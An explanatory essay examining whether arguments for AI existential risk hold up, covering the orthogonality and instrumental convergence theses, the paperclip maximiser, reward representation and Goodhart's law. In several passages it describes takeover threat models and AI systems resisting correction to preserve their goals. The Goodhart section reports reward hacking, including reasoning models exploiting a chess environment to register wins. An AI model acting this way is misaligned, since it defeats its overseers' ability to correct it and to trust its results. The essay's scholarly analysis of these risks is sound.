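# Whether Intelligence Is General Reasoning or Single-Goal Optimisation: An Objection to AI Risk Arguments

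## The risk argument and its terms

Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity describe an intelligent machine as an optimiser, which has one fixed objective, compares the actions open to it and takes the one that scores best. Some critics hold that real intelligence is a general power of reasoning, which an agent can apply to its own aims as well as to the means of achieving them. Others doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more of than a person. Defenders reply that a system could be dangerously capable without thinking the way humans do. The dispute is partly philosophical, about whether reason can judge goals at all, and partly empirical, with evidence from animals, people and trained AI systems. The two sides also often misunderstand each other, because "intelligent", "general" and "narrow" each have more than one meaning in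 this debate.

The statistician I. J. Good gave an early version of the worry in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, but a lot of later writing on AI risk is in effect about what happens if the machine is not docile.

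### Two premises and a conclusion

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, boil the modern argument down to this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity, that is, a risk of human extinction.

Müller and Cannon set out the argument to criticise it, charging that its two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. They call premise 1 the singularity claim, after a common name for the moment when machines overtake people. Premise 2 is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named and defended.

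The risk argument uses the singularity claim to argue that AI would be powerful, and the orthogonality thesis to argue that such an intelligent system would not necessarily be good.

Müller and Cannon collect the usual support for the singularity claim from Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. On this view, AI is heading towards roughly human-level systems, those systems could improve themselves or build their successors, and it is hard to control something more intelligent than oneself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe two other ways people might lose control. Software is easy to copy, so capable systems might become so numerous that they could seize power by cooperating. People might also hand over power voluntarily because the systems are useful, as when a military lets AI run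 its drones. Bales and colleagues prefer the term "supercapability" to "superintelligence" because they think the argument depends on skill at the tasks that help in gaining power, whether or not that skill comes from one unified general intelligence.

### Bostrom's definitions

In his 2003 essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a mind far better than even the most gifted people at almost everything, from original scientific work to sound judgment and dealing with others. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a similar definition. Both require breadth. As Wilks (2019) observed, computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains such as arithmetic and chess, so without this requirement superintelligence would already exist. Bostrom excluded Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it was smart in only one domain.

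*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which discusses how intelligence relates to goals, uses a different definition of intelligence, roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. This is instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to whatever goal one has. General intelligence, by contrast, is competence across a wide range of tasks and environments, and some critics include in it the ability to question one's own goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) quotes a much-cited definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition combines an instrumental element ("achieve goals") with breadth ("wide range"), and it does not require the goals to be worth achieving.

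An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to another goal. If someone saves money to see Antarctica, saving money is an instrumental goal and seeing Antarctica is a final goal, or at least closer to one.

Bostrom uses these terms to state the orthogonality thesis, that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could in principle have almost any final goal. He pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at every point on the graph. His own wording is "more or less any", which allows for some small exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

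Bostrom's thesis is weaker than the claim that all goals are equally rational. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that fall on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit calls the preference irrational. Bostrom leaves that open, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and excellent planning is all that Bostrom means by intelligence. He defines it this narrowly because he wants to know what a system would do, and a system that fails a philosophical test of rationality may still have a large effect on the world. The thesis also allows for a machine that understands ethics. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, defends it by arguing that a superintelligence might know which goals are morally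 adequate, and be able to reconsider its own, yet in most situations have no instrumental reason to change them.

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that some instrumental goals would help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, resources, better technology, greater intelligence, and goal integrity. Goal integrity means preserving one's present final goals, which is useful because an agent that abandons a goal is less likely to achieve it. The thesis may hold for some of these instrumental goals and not others. Bales and colleagues report an argument by Peter Salib that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling the goals of its improved successor.

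Bostrom's best-known illustration of the argument is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the 2003 essay, it resists any attempt to change that goal and turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It bears no ill will towards people, who are just in the way or made of useful material.

The example also shows that the two-premise version leaves out instrumental convergence. A machine with a strange goal and great power might simply ignore us. Instrumental convergence brings it into conflict with people, since almost any large project competes for the same matter and energy. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017), a map of the argument in the 2014 book, shows three separate supports for the takeover scenario: the machine's power, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Müller and Cannon's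 version is a fair summary, but it should include the third support.

### Possible minds and likely minds

One can read the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which minds are possible or about which minds people are likely to build. Bostrom says explicitly that he means logical possibility, so each point on his graph represents an agent that could exist without contradiction. He adds in a footnote that this does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a particular final goal.

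There is a strong case for the *orthogonality thesis* on the possibility reading. An entry on the thesis at LessWrong, a discussion site for AI risk, supports it with a thought experiment in which aliens offer you a fortune to bring about some outcome, however silly. However well you could work out how to do it, an agent that wanted the outcome for its own sake could do at least as well. According to the entry, this would be false if an agent could go on wanting paperclips for their own sake only by being too unreflective to notice how pointless they are, and if the same defect made it worse at planning. An agent paid to make paperclips would then do better than one that wanted them for their own sake. A critic would have to show something like this to refute even the possibility reading.

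But suppose the possibility reading is true. How far does it get the risk argument?

The possibility reading usefully rebuts the claim that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be wise enough to be safe, but it gives no probability that an actual superintelligence would have a harmful goal. Similarly, a patient who knows that her pharmacist could put any pill into any size of bottle knows not to judge the contents by the bottle's size, but she would have to find out about the pharmacist to learn how likely her own bottle is to contain poison. The risk argument's conclusion is about actual machines, so the argument needs a further premise about how machines come by their goals.

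With extinction at stake, even a tiny probability might be enough, and Müller and Cannon grant that the subject deserves discussion even if the chance of a singularity is very small. But calling a probability tiny is still an estimate, and showing that something is logically possible doesn't provide one.

The word "orthogonal" makes the gap easy to miss. Statisticians sometimes use it for uncorrelated variables, and a reader with that meaning in mind may imagine superintelligences as random draws from the space of all goals. Most of those goals leave no room for people, so disaster looks nearly certain. Bostrom's paper doesn't argue that goals would be drawn at random. He says that simple goals, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build into a machine than humanlike values. This implies that the odds are uneven and unfavourable to us, but it is a claim about likelihood, separate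 from orthogonality, and he defends it only briefly.

The better evidence about likelihood comes from how developers train systems now. Bales and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a central technique of contemporary AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a reward signal, and changes so as to get more reward, without the designer writing the behaviour in. This can go wrong in at least two ways. First, the reward may fail to capture what the designer wanted. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, steered in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Second, the system may learn something that fits its training but carries over badly to other settings. Another system learned to collect shields in a game with monsters and kept collecting them in versions without monsters, where shields were useless.

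These cases are good evidence that designers do not reliably get the behaviour they intended, but much weaker evidence for arbitrary goals, since points and shields were both obviously connected with the task. Bales and colleagues also report Ben Goertzel's observation that human intentions, technical limits and training materials will constrain the goals of future systems, and conclude that both sides should pay more attention to the particular goals such systems are likely to have. That seems right, and it means that the dispute over likelihood is mostly about engineering.

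### Narrow goals and narrow competence

People use "narrow" to describe both the ability of a chess program, which can do only one thing, and the single goal of the imagined paperclip maximiser, which can do nearly everything. The table separates these two meanings.

| | Competent in one or a few domains | Competent in many domains |
|---|---|---|
| **One fixed final goal** | A chess program such as Deep Blue | The imagined paperclip maximiser |
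| **Several competing goals** | A driving system that trades speed off against safety and comfort | A human being |

From here on, a narrow system means one in the left-hand column, whatever its goals. As Müller and Cannon note, the chess program optimises its play but has no information about the rest of the world, including what the pieces look like. They also retell a story by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, in which a computer has the goal of maximising its chess performance. After much self-improvement, it infers that computing power, electricity and its own survival would all help, and it may even conclude that killing everyone is the safest course. Its goal remains chess throughout, and the danger comes with its broader competence, a move from left to right along the top row.

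Even if intelligence is general, it does not follow that a paperclip maximiser, which has only one goal, cannot be very intelligent. Anyone making this objection also has to show that an agent with broad enough competence would come to have several goals, or goals open to revision. That may be true, but it needs an argument.

Human beings occupy the bottom right cell, and Bostrom agrees. In the 2003 essay he describes human motivation as an evolved mixture of competing drives, desires, plans and ideals that may have no top goal. He thought a superintelligence might be different, and for safety he recommended building it with a clearly identified top goal, because a machine with a friendly top goal would have no reason to give that goal up. The single-goal architecture that many critics find implausible was therefore partly a design proposal in that essay.

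The driving system is the hardest entry to classify, because a system can weigh many considerations and still have one objective. If its designers combine speed, safety and comfort into one overall score, one could say that it has a single objective with several parts, and it would then belong one row up.

Existing AI no longer fits neatly in the left-hand column either. In 2018, Everitt and colleagues wrote that every AI at the time achieved goals only within a rather narrow domain. In 2024, Bales and colleagues described language models that wrote code, held conversations and scored highly on standardised tests. These systems belong further to the right, but it is much less clear which row they belong in.

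### Three complaints about "linear" intelligence

Critics of the optimiser picture sometimes call it "linear", a loose term for at least three complaints that affect different parts of the risk argument.

One complaint is about weighted sums. Suppose the driving system awards a trip so many points for speed and so many for safety, and adds them up. Then a large enough gain in speed can always pay for some loss of safety, and many people would say that values do not work like that. If the risk argument did depend on weighted sums, the mistake would affect the step from having a goal to pursuing it without limit. A machine that values the billionth paperclip as much as the first never has enough of them. Both premises would survive. But nothing in Bostrom's definitions requires a weighted sum. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent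 prefers, and the numbers can level off after ten paperclips or drop sharply whenever anyone gets hurt. (Standard decision theory does multiply these numbers by probabilities and add up the results. That is a different sum, taken over the ways an action might turn out.)

Critics also object to the assumption that an AI has only one objective, which never changes. This objection does address a real position. Müller and Cannon quote Russell's summary of how the field works: "we build optimising machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go". If advanced systems turned out to have many shifting goals, the paperclip story would be a poor guide to them, and goal integrity would lose much of its force. Eric Drexler, whose work both surveys report, goes further, arguing that advanced AI need not have goals of the relevant kind at all. If so, this would weaken the orthogonality thesis on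 its likelihood reading, and with it the prediction that AI systems will seek power. The possibility reading would be unaffected unless the critic could also show that a highly intelligent agent *must* revise its goals. Everitt and colleagues mention a practical worry about Drexler's alternative. Even if goalless tools are possible, competing organisations may have strong incentives to build agents, because agents can do more for them.

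The remaining complaint is about how intelligence is measured. Talk of machines reaching the human level and then passing it assumes that all minds have a place on one scale, which is known as the linear model of intelligence. Müller and Cannon remark in passing that it is doubtful whether intelligence or goals can vary along just one dimension. The complaint applies mainly to the singularity claim. Everitt and colleagues report two related points from the computer scientist Toby Walsh. The first is that growth that looks explosive on one measure of intelligence may look ordinary on another, such as a logarithmic one. The second is that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however much its thinking is sped up, so improving one component of intelligence does not guarantee improvement in the others.

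If there is no single scale of intelligence, "superintelligent" has no precise meaning and forecasts of an intelligence explosion become hard to state. The orthogonality thesis is less affected, since one can restate it with "any combination of abilities" in place of "any level of intelligence". The singularity claim about control also depends less on a single scale than it seems to, because Bales and colleagues' concept of supercapability requires no overall ranking of minds. A system that was much better than people at developing weapons, spreading misinformation and making money on the stock market could be very hard to control, even if it was very bad at many things a child can do.

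## How optimising a single objective works, and why it goes to extremes

The optimiser in the risk argument comes from decision theory and has only a few parts. There is a set of actions the agent could take. For each action the agent has a prediction, which lists the possible outcomes with a probability for each. A utility function gives every outcome a number. The agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. In symbols, the expected utility of an action a is

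EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a, and U(o) is the utility of o.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and a player guesses, before they settle, whether there will be zero, one or two heads. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, "zero" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time and "one" is right half the time. If utility is dollars won, the three guesses have expected utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so the player should guess "one". If the coins turn out to be biased, a good player will notice and may switch to another guess. This changes the player's probabilities (P) but not its utility function (U). In this model, an agent's goal stays the same however much it learns about the world.

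### Broad competence, fixed goal

Legg and Hutter turned their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as the coin game. V(π, μ), which is at most 1, is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. The sum runs over every environment of this kind that a computer program could describe. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. Legg and Hutter weight simple environments more heavily so that agents do better on average if they follow Occam's razor and prefer simple explanations.

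Breadth counts for a lot in the formula. Deep Blue scores badly because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score below a very crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

In every environment, the agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that "in a sense its goal is fixed", although what earns the reward varies. If an agent worked out how to win a game, decided the game was pointless and stopped playing, its score would fall. So the measure can't help settle whether general intelligence includes the ability to judge goals, since it gives no credit for that ability and penalises an agent that acts on it.

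AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter, has the highest possible score. At each step it considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, works through the possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It is an expected-utility maximiser with a general method of prediction. Nobody can build it, because no program can compute K and the rest of the calculation would take far too long. AIXI is good evidence that an agent could in theory combine enormous breadth with a single fixed goal, but weak evidence about the machines people could make.

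The formula also bears on the complaint that minds have no single scale. It gives every agent one number, but that number depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter note that switching languages changes K by at most a constant, which they expect to be small for reasonable choices. Still, a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes the choice as "highly nontrivial" and treats Legg and Hutter's measure as one of a family of measures that weight environments differently. Each measure provides a single scale, but different measures may rank the same two agents in different orders.

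### Dividing up the land

Suppose an agent has 100 units of land to divide between paperclip factories (x units) and wilderness (w units), and it maximises the utility function x + 0.9w. It will build factories on all 100 units, even though it values wilderness nearly as much as factories. Converting a unit of wilderness always gains 1 and loses 0.9, however little wilderness is left.

If the utility function is instead √x + 0.9√w, both goods have diminishing returns, so each extra factory adds less than the last. The best split is where a little more land would add the same utility to either use. This happens when √w = 0.9√x, or w = 0.81x, which gives about 55 units of factories and 45 of wilderness. The agent still maximises one fixed objective, but it does not go to an extreme.

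If wilderness has no weight, an agent that maximises x uses all 100 units for factories. An agent that maximises √x does the same, because each additional factory still adds some value. Diminishing returns lead an agent to preserve only things it values, and to preserve little of what it values slightly. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.9, about one unit of wilderness survives.

An optimiser might give up all of one thing it values for another because its utility function is linear, but it would give up things it does not value because the function omits them. The paperclip story is about omission, so a critic who shows that sensible values are never linear has found a real flaw in some utility functions but has not answered the story.

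Stuart Russell's well-known general version of the point about omission is that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, the system will often push the unconstrained ones to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about those. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue similarly in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that optimisation will increase an objective very slightly even when this causes very large losses in the features the objective leaves out.

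Leaving something out of the objective is harmful only if it competes with something the agent values. If the wilderness stood on rock where nobody could build a factory, the agent would have no reason to touch it. In the land example, factories and wilderness compete because x and w must add up to 100. The risk argument uses instrumental convergence to show that such competition exists, so it depends heavily on how far that thesis holds.

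A cap on the utility function does not always prevent extreme plans. Suppose utility equals the number of paperclips up to ten and stays flat after that. If each unit of land reliably makes one paperclip, the agent is indifferent between all plans with at least ten units of factories, and how much wilderness survives depends on how it breaks ties. But if each unit has a one in ten chance of failing, an eleventh unit makes it more likely that at least ten paperclips appear, and a twelfth makes it more likely still. The agent goes on to use all 100 units, because the later gains are tiny but the utility function has no penalty for using more land.

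One alternative is to change the rule for choosing. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, mention proposals for satisficing, where an agent looks for an action that is good enough instead of the best one. Fourteen units of land give a better than 99% chance of ten paperclips, so an agent content with 99% could stop there. (It could also take all 100, which is good enough too.)

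### A compromise that no weighted sum picks

Diminishing returns don't explain every kind of balance. Suppose an agent cares about safety and speed, and has three options that score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on them. Many people would choose the last one, but no weighted sum of the two scores ranks it first. If safety has a positive weight a and speed has a positive weight b, the last option scores 4a + 4b, while the other two score 10a and 10b. The larger of those is always at least 5a + 5b.

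The Pareto front is the set of options where improving on one value means losing something on another. Vamplew and colleagues state the general result that no linear weighting will favour options where the front curves inwards, as it does at (4, 4).

An agent that maximises the *smaller* of the two scores does pick (4, 4), because 4 is greater than 0. The smaller score is a single number for each option, so this agent is still optimising a single objective. The example is therefore a decisive objection to weighted sums but not an objection to utility functions in general.

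Scores that build up over time complicate this. Suppose the agent earns (10, 0) on Monday and can choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10) on Tuesday. Its totals will be (20, 0) or (10, 10), so it should choose the second. If it had earned (0, 10) on Monday, it should choose the first. A reward that depends only on what happens on Tuesday can't produce both choices. The agent needs some memory of Monday, so whether "one number" is enough depends partly on what information can go into that number.

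### Whether one reward is enough

Reinforcement learning usually gives a system a scalar reward, a single number at each step. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising such a reward could be enough to produce most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the places and perhaps bluff to mislead thieves. The paper's best evidence is AlphaZero, a program whose reward is zero until the end of a game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. From this reward alone, AlphaZero found new opening sequences in Go and learned to balance attack with defence, and the same method worked in chess and shogi. These are all board games with clear rules, and Silver and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to richer environments.

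If the conjecture is right, a system could have one simple goal and very broad competence. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects and ends up quarrying, inventing technologies and founding a corporation. They present this as an encouraging example, but Vamplew and colleagues point out that it closely resembles the paperclip maximiser.

Vamplew and colleagues mainly object that intelligent agents have many objectives, which a scalar reward cannot properly represent. Much of their evidence comes from biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water, company and sex, even though evolution may select for reproduction alone. Even the drive for salt involves taste receptors, signals from ingestion and detectors in the blood. Pain needs a more immediate response than hunger. Parts of the brain may compare values on something like a common scale,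 but the weights change, so food counts for more when the animal is hungry.

This is good evidence against a fixed weighted sum of drives. It is weaker evidence against a utility function, which can treat hunger as part of the situation and give food more value when the animal is hungry. But that flexibility makes it easy to describe almost anything as a maximiser. Silver and colleagues themselves note that for any behaviour one could in principle design a reward that induces it. The risk argument depends on predictions about behaviour, and a description that fits every possible squirrel can't be used to predict how a particular squirrel will behave.

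Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, answer a more exact question: which preferences can a reward represent? They start from an agent's preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A classic theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that some utility function represents these preferences, by its expected value, if and only if they meet four conditions:

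- **Completeness.** Of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** An agent that likes apples at least as much as bananas, and bananas at least as much as chocolate, likes apples at least as much as chocolate.
- **Independence.** If it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
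- **Continuity.** If a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

These conditions give one number for a whole history. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience requires exactly one more condition, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, putting the same experience t in front of two histories must multiply the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. The value of t followed by a history h is then r(t) + γ(t) × u(h), where r(t) is the reward for t and u(h) is the value of h. The agent that balances safety against speed breaks this condition, because Monday's result changes which result is better on Tuesday. Letting the reward also depend on the running totals fixes this.

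Other goals break the earlier conditions. For example, a taxi might have to earn as much as it can while keeping its expected accidents at 2 or below. A careful plan earns 10 with 1 expected accident, and a reckless plan earns 20 with 3, so the taxi prefers the careful plan. But if a coin toss decides whether the taxi follows its chosen plan or stays in the garage, the reckless plan has only 1.5 expected accidents, which is within the limit. It also earns more on average than the careful plan, so the taxi now prefers it. This reversal breaks independence, and Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. An agent that puts even a tiny gain in safety ahead of any gain in speed breaks continuity, and Vamplew and colleagues are right that no scalar can represent such an ordering.

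Completeness looks like the most promising condition for a critic to attack. Bowling and colleagues mention the view that virtues such as justice and mercy may be incomparable, which is different from being equally good. If a thoughtful agent can have such values, a single number can't represent its goals. That would be a substantive claim about goals, and much harder to establish than the failure of weighted sums. Even if it were true, a machine with simpler goals might still be dangerous.

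### Goodhart's law

Developers can't write down everything people care about, so they optimise a stand-in, or proxy. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In the land example, suppose that people want to maximise √x + 0.9√w, but the system maximises x alone. With no factories, the value of people's goal is 9. It rises to about 13.5 as factories spread to 55 units, so x is a good proxy up to that point. It then falls to 10 as the last of the wilderness disappears. If people had given wilderness a weight of 1.1, the value would have started at 11 and still ended at 10, leaving them worse off than if the system had done nothing.

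Maier and colleagues use Goodhart's law to defend the worry about optimisation in its current form. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training does not produce a system that perfectly satisfies the objective developers set.
2. That objective does not perfectly capture what the developers want.
3. Under strong enough optimisation, these gaps can make further optimisation harmful.
4. A capable agent with the wrong goal would also resist correction, because survival and goal integrity help with almost any goal.

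They conclude that developers need to limit in advance how far they optimise general-purpose AI, because nobody can predict where the harm will begin.

The claim about training rests on standard learning theory, which splits a system's shortfall into three errors. The model may be unable to represent the ideal solution, the data are finite, and the search stops before it finds the best available answer. These errors can partly cancel out, because the search optimises the score on the training data, and a search that stops early sometimes does better on new cases than one that finishes. Maier and colleagues instead treat all three errors as non-negative, so that any one of them would be enough to cause a shortfall. Their conclusion still holds, because no search can find an ideal solution that the model is unable to represent. But this shows only that some shortfall exists, and even an image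 classifier that gets one picture in a billion wrong falls short of its objective.

Maier and colleagues argue informally that misspecification is inevitable because human wishes are vague and depend on context. They add that even a single person rarely has a coherent utility function. That is plausible, but it is a problem for what follows, because the mathematics of Goodhart's law represents the real goal as a single number.

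Most of the mathematics comes from El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal, and examine what happens to G among the options with the highest M. Similarly, the people with the top marks in an exam are some mixture of the very able and the very lucky. The proportions depend on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how common extreme luck is compared with extreme ability.

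El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume that G and ξ are independent. If both are normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top options falls to zero, but extremely slowly. If G is evenly spread between 0 and 1 and ξ is exponential, the goal improves for a while and then levels off, so further optimisation is useless but harmless. If ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation among the top options becomes negative. Their rule of thumb for thick tails is that a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal justifies selecting roughly the top half of options, but no fewer, and that selecting the top 1% safely would need a correlation of about 0.99995.

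Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. When both are normally distributed, they find what they call a benign Goodhart's law: if the goal varies more than the discrepancy, it keeps rising without limit as the proxy rises, even though the correlation fades. For example, if the two are independent and the goal has four times the variance of the discrepancy, each extra point on the proxy adds about 0.8 of a point to the goal.

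They also construct a case with a thick-tailed discrepancy that tends to be large exactly when the goal is small. Optimising the proxy then drives the goal down to its minimum, and a thinner tail makes it fall faster. Doubling the threshold on the proxy divides the expected goal by about 4 for one tail, and by about 16 for a thinner one. So thicker tails are not always worse, and the outcome depends heavily on how the discrepancy is related to the goal.

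Whether the discrepancy depends on the goal may matter even more than the tails. If the two are independent, a high score on the proxy is never evidence that the goal is low, so choosing from the high scorers can't do worse on average than choosing at random. Over-optimisation can then erase all the earlier gains, but it can't leave people worse off on average than when they started. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's catastrophic result, in which the goal falls without limit, requires the discrepancy to depend on the goal. Competition for resources can create that dependence. In the land example, the system raises its score by using up what people value and the proxy omits.

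Maier and colleagues acknowledge that these theorems cover only particular families of distributions. They still call the harmful regime a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, because the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. This inference is the weakest step in the mathematical argument. Having many dimensions does not by itself produce thick tails, since the sum of many small, bounded and independent errors has a thin one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that feedback between an algorithm and the environment it changes might produce thick tails, which is a better reason for concern. That seems more likely for powerful systems, but it remains a hypothesis.

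Real AI systems have also optimised a proxy without achieving the intended goal. Besides the boat that circled for points, Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were told to win against a chess engine. Once the models inferred that the engine was too strong to beat legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win. These cases show that the problem occurs in modern systems, but not that it is the default or that it gets worse without limit.

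The Goodhart argument treats the training process as the optimiser, selecting among possible models, but the claim about resisting correction requires the trained model itself to be an optimiser that protects its goals. Maier and colleagues argue that this model almost surely does not satisfy its training objective. It might pursue some other goal just as single-mindedly, or it might not pursue any one goal consistently. Their argument assumes instrumental convergence, and they support this assumption with earlier theoretical work and some worrying behaviour in controlled experiments, but the Goodhart theorems do not establish it. One can accept their proofs about proxies and still doubt that a capable system must behave like an expected-utility maximiser.

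## The charge that the argument uses two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon think the two-premise argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses, so its conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true. Similarly, a white grand piano is light, and light things are easy to carry, but it does not follow that the piano is easy to carry, because "light" means pale in the first premise and not heavy in the second.

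They accept both premises, each in its own sense. They label general intelligence G and instrumental intelligence I, and read the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent(G) AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence(I) can go with any goal.
3. Therefore superintelligent(G, I) AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The G in premise 1 comes from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and the I in premise 2 comes from the narrower definition of intelligence he uses to defend the orthogonality thesis.

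Müller and Cannon say it doesn't help to reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so that whatever holds for instrumental intelligence also holds for general intelligence. Premise 2 would show that an agent with superb instrumental intelligence could have a terrible goal, but not that this agent could also have the rest of general intelligence, which might be exactly what rules out terrible goals.

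So the argument must use "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. Müller and Cannon try each sense in turn and conclude that neither makes both premises true.

### If both premises mean general intelligence

On this reading, premise 2 says that a mind better than ours at everything, including ethics, could have any goal at all. Müller and Cannon find that hard to believe, because people can reflect on their goals. Someone whose parents raised her to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of her life, and stop. People also weigh conflicting goals against each other, and they can imagine moral progress for themselves and their societies. Müller and Cannon ask why a far more capable mind would be unable to do the same.

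Müller and Cannon offer the defender four answers. Intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, might be able to but never do so, might reflect on their goals without revising them, or might revise them without acting on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reject all four because people do sometimes reflect, revise and act.

The human evidence shows only that a general intelligence *can* sometimes give up a bad goal. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a general intelligence could have such a goal. To contradict the thesis, Müller and Cannon would need to show that any sufficiently intelligent agent *would* give up a disastrous goal. The human evidence doesn't show that, since thoughtful people reflect for years and still end up wanting very different things.

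Müller and Cannon also take the orthogonality thesis to deny any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Bostrom's claim is weaker, since it concerns the goals an agent has, not what it can think about. In a reply to their paper, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that a superintelligence must be able to reason about ethics, because ethics is one of the domains in which it exceeds people by definition. He also rules out an agent that revises its goals without acting on the new ones, because in AI theory a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. Whether reflection would change an agent's final goals remains an open question that can't be settled by either definition of intelligence.

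Müller and Cannon suggest that the defender could appeal to relativism. If no goal is better than any other, reflection can't reveal a better one. But then, they say, a person who warns of extinction can only mean that it is a risk according to her own ethics, and she could not discuss it with someone whose ethics differed. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is highly sceptical of objective moral truths, yet says he argues about ethics almost every day. The thesis also doesn't need relativism, as Parfit's future-Tuesday example shows.

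### If both premises mean instrumental intelligence

The program AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, yet it poses no threat to anyone. Müller and Cannon ask whether this is because it has too little instrumental intelligence or because its skill is too specific to one game. More computing power helps it find better moves, but won't make it take its electricity supply into account, because its model of the world doesn't include electricity.

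Müller and Cannon use "frame" for what an agent treats as relevant to its task. The term comes from the frame problem in AI, which in its most general form is the problem of specifying what is relevant in a situation. People move between frames easily. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. She may also leave the game because something more important has come up.

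To endanger humanity, a Go program would have to reason outside the frame of the board. Russell's example of this kind of step is a machine that works out that it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Müller and Cannon ask what sort of mind could work that out. If a machine can realise that its survival matters for fetching the coffee, they see no reason why it couldn't also realise that it might matter whether the coffee is worth fetching, and they think any stopping point is arbitrary. They conclude that a machine confined to a narrow frame is harmless, while one that can widen its frame has the kind of intelligence that can question its goals.

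They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier has an order and looks for good ways to carry it out. His problem, roughly to fight and stay alive, stays the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, because what matters changes as the battle develops, and she may realise that it is better to lose this battle in order to win the war.

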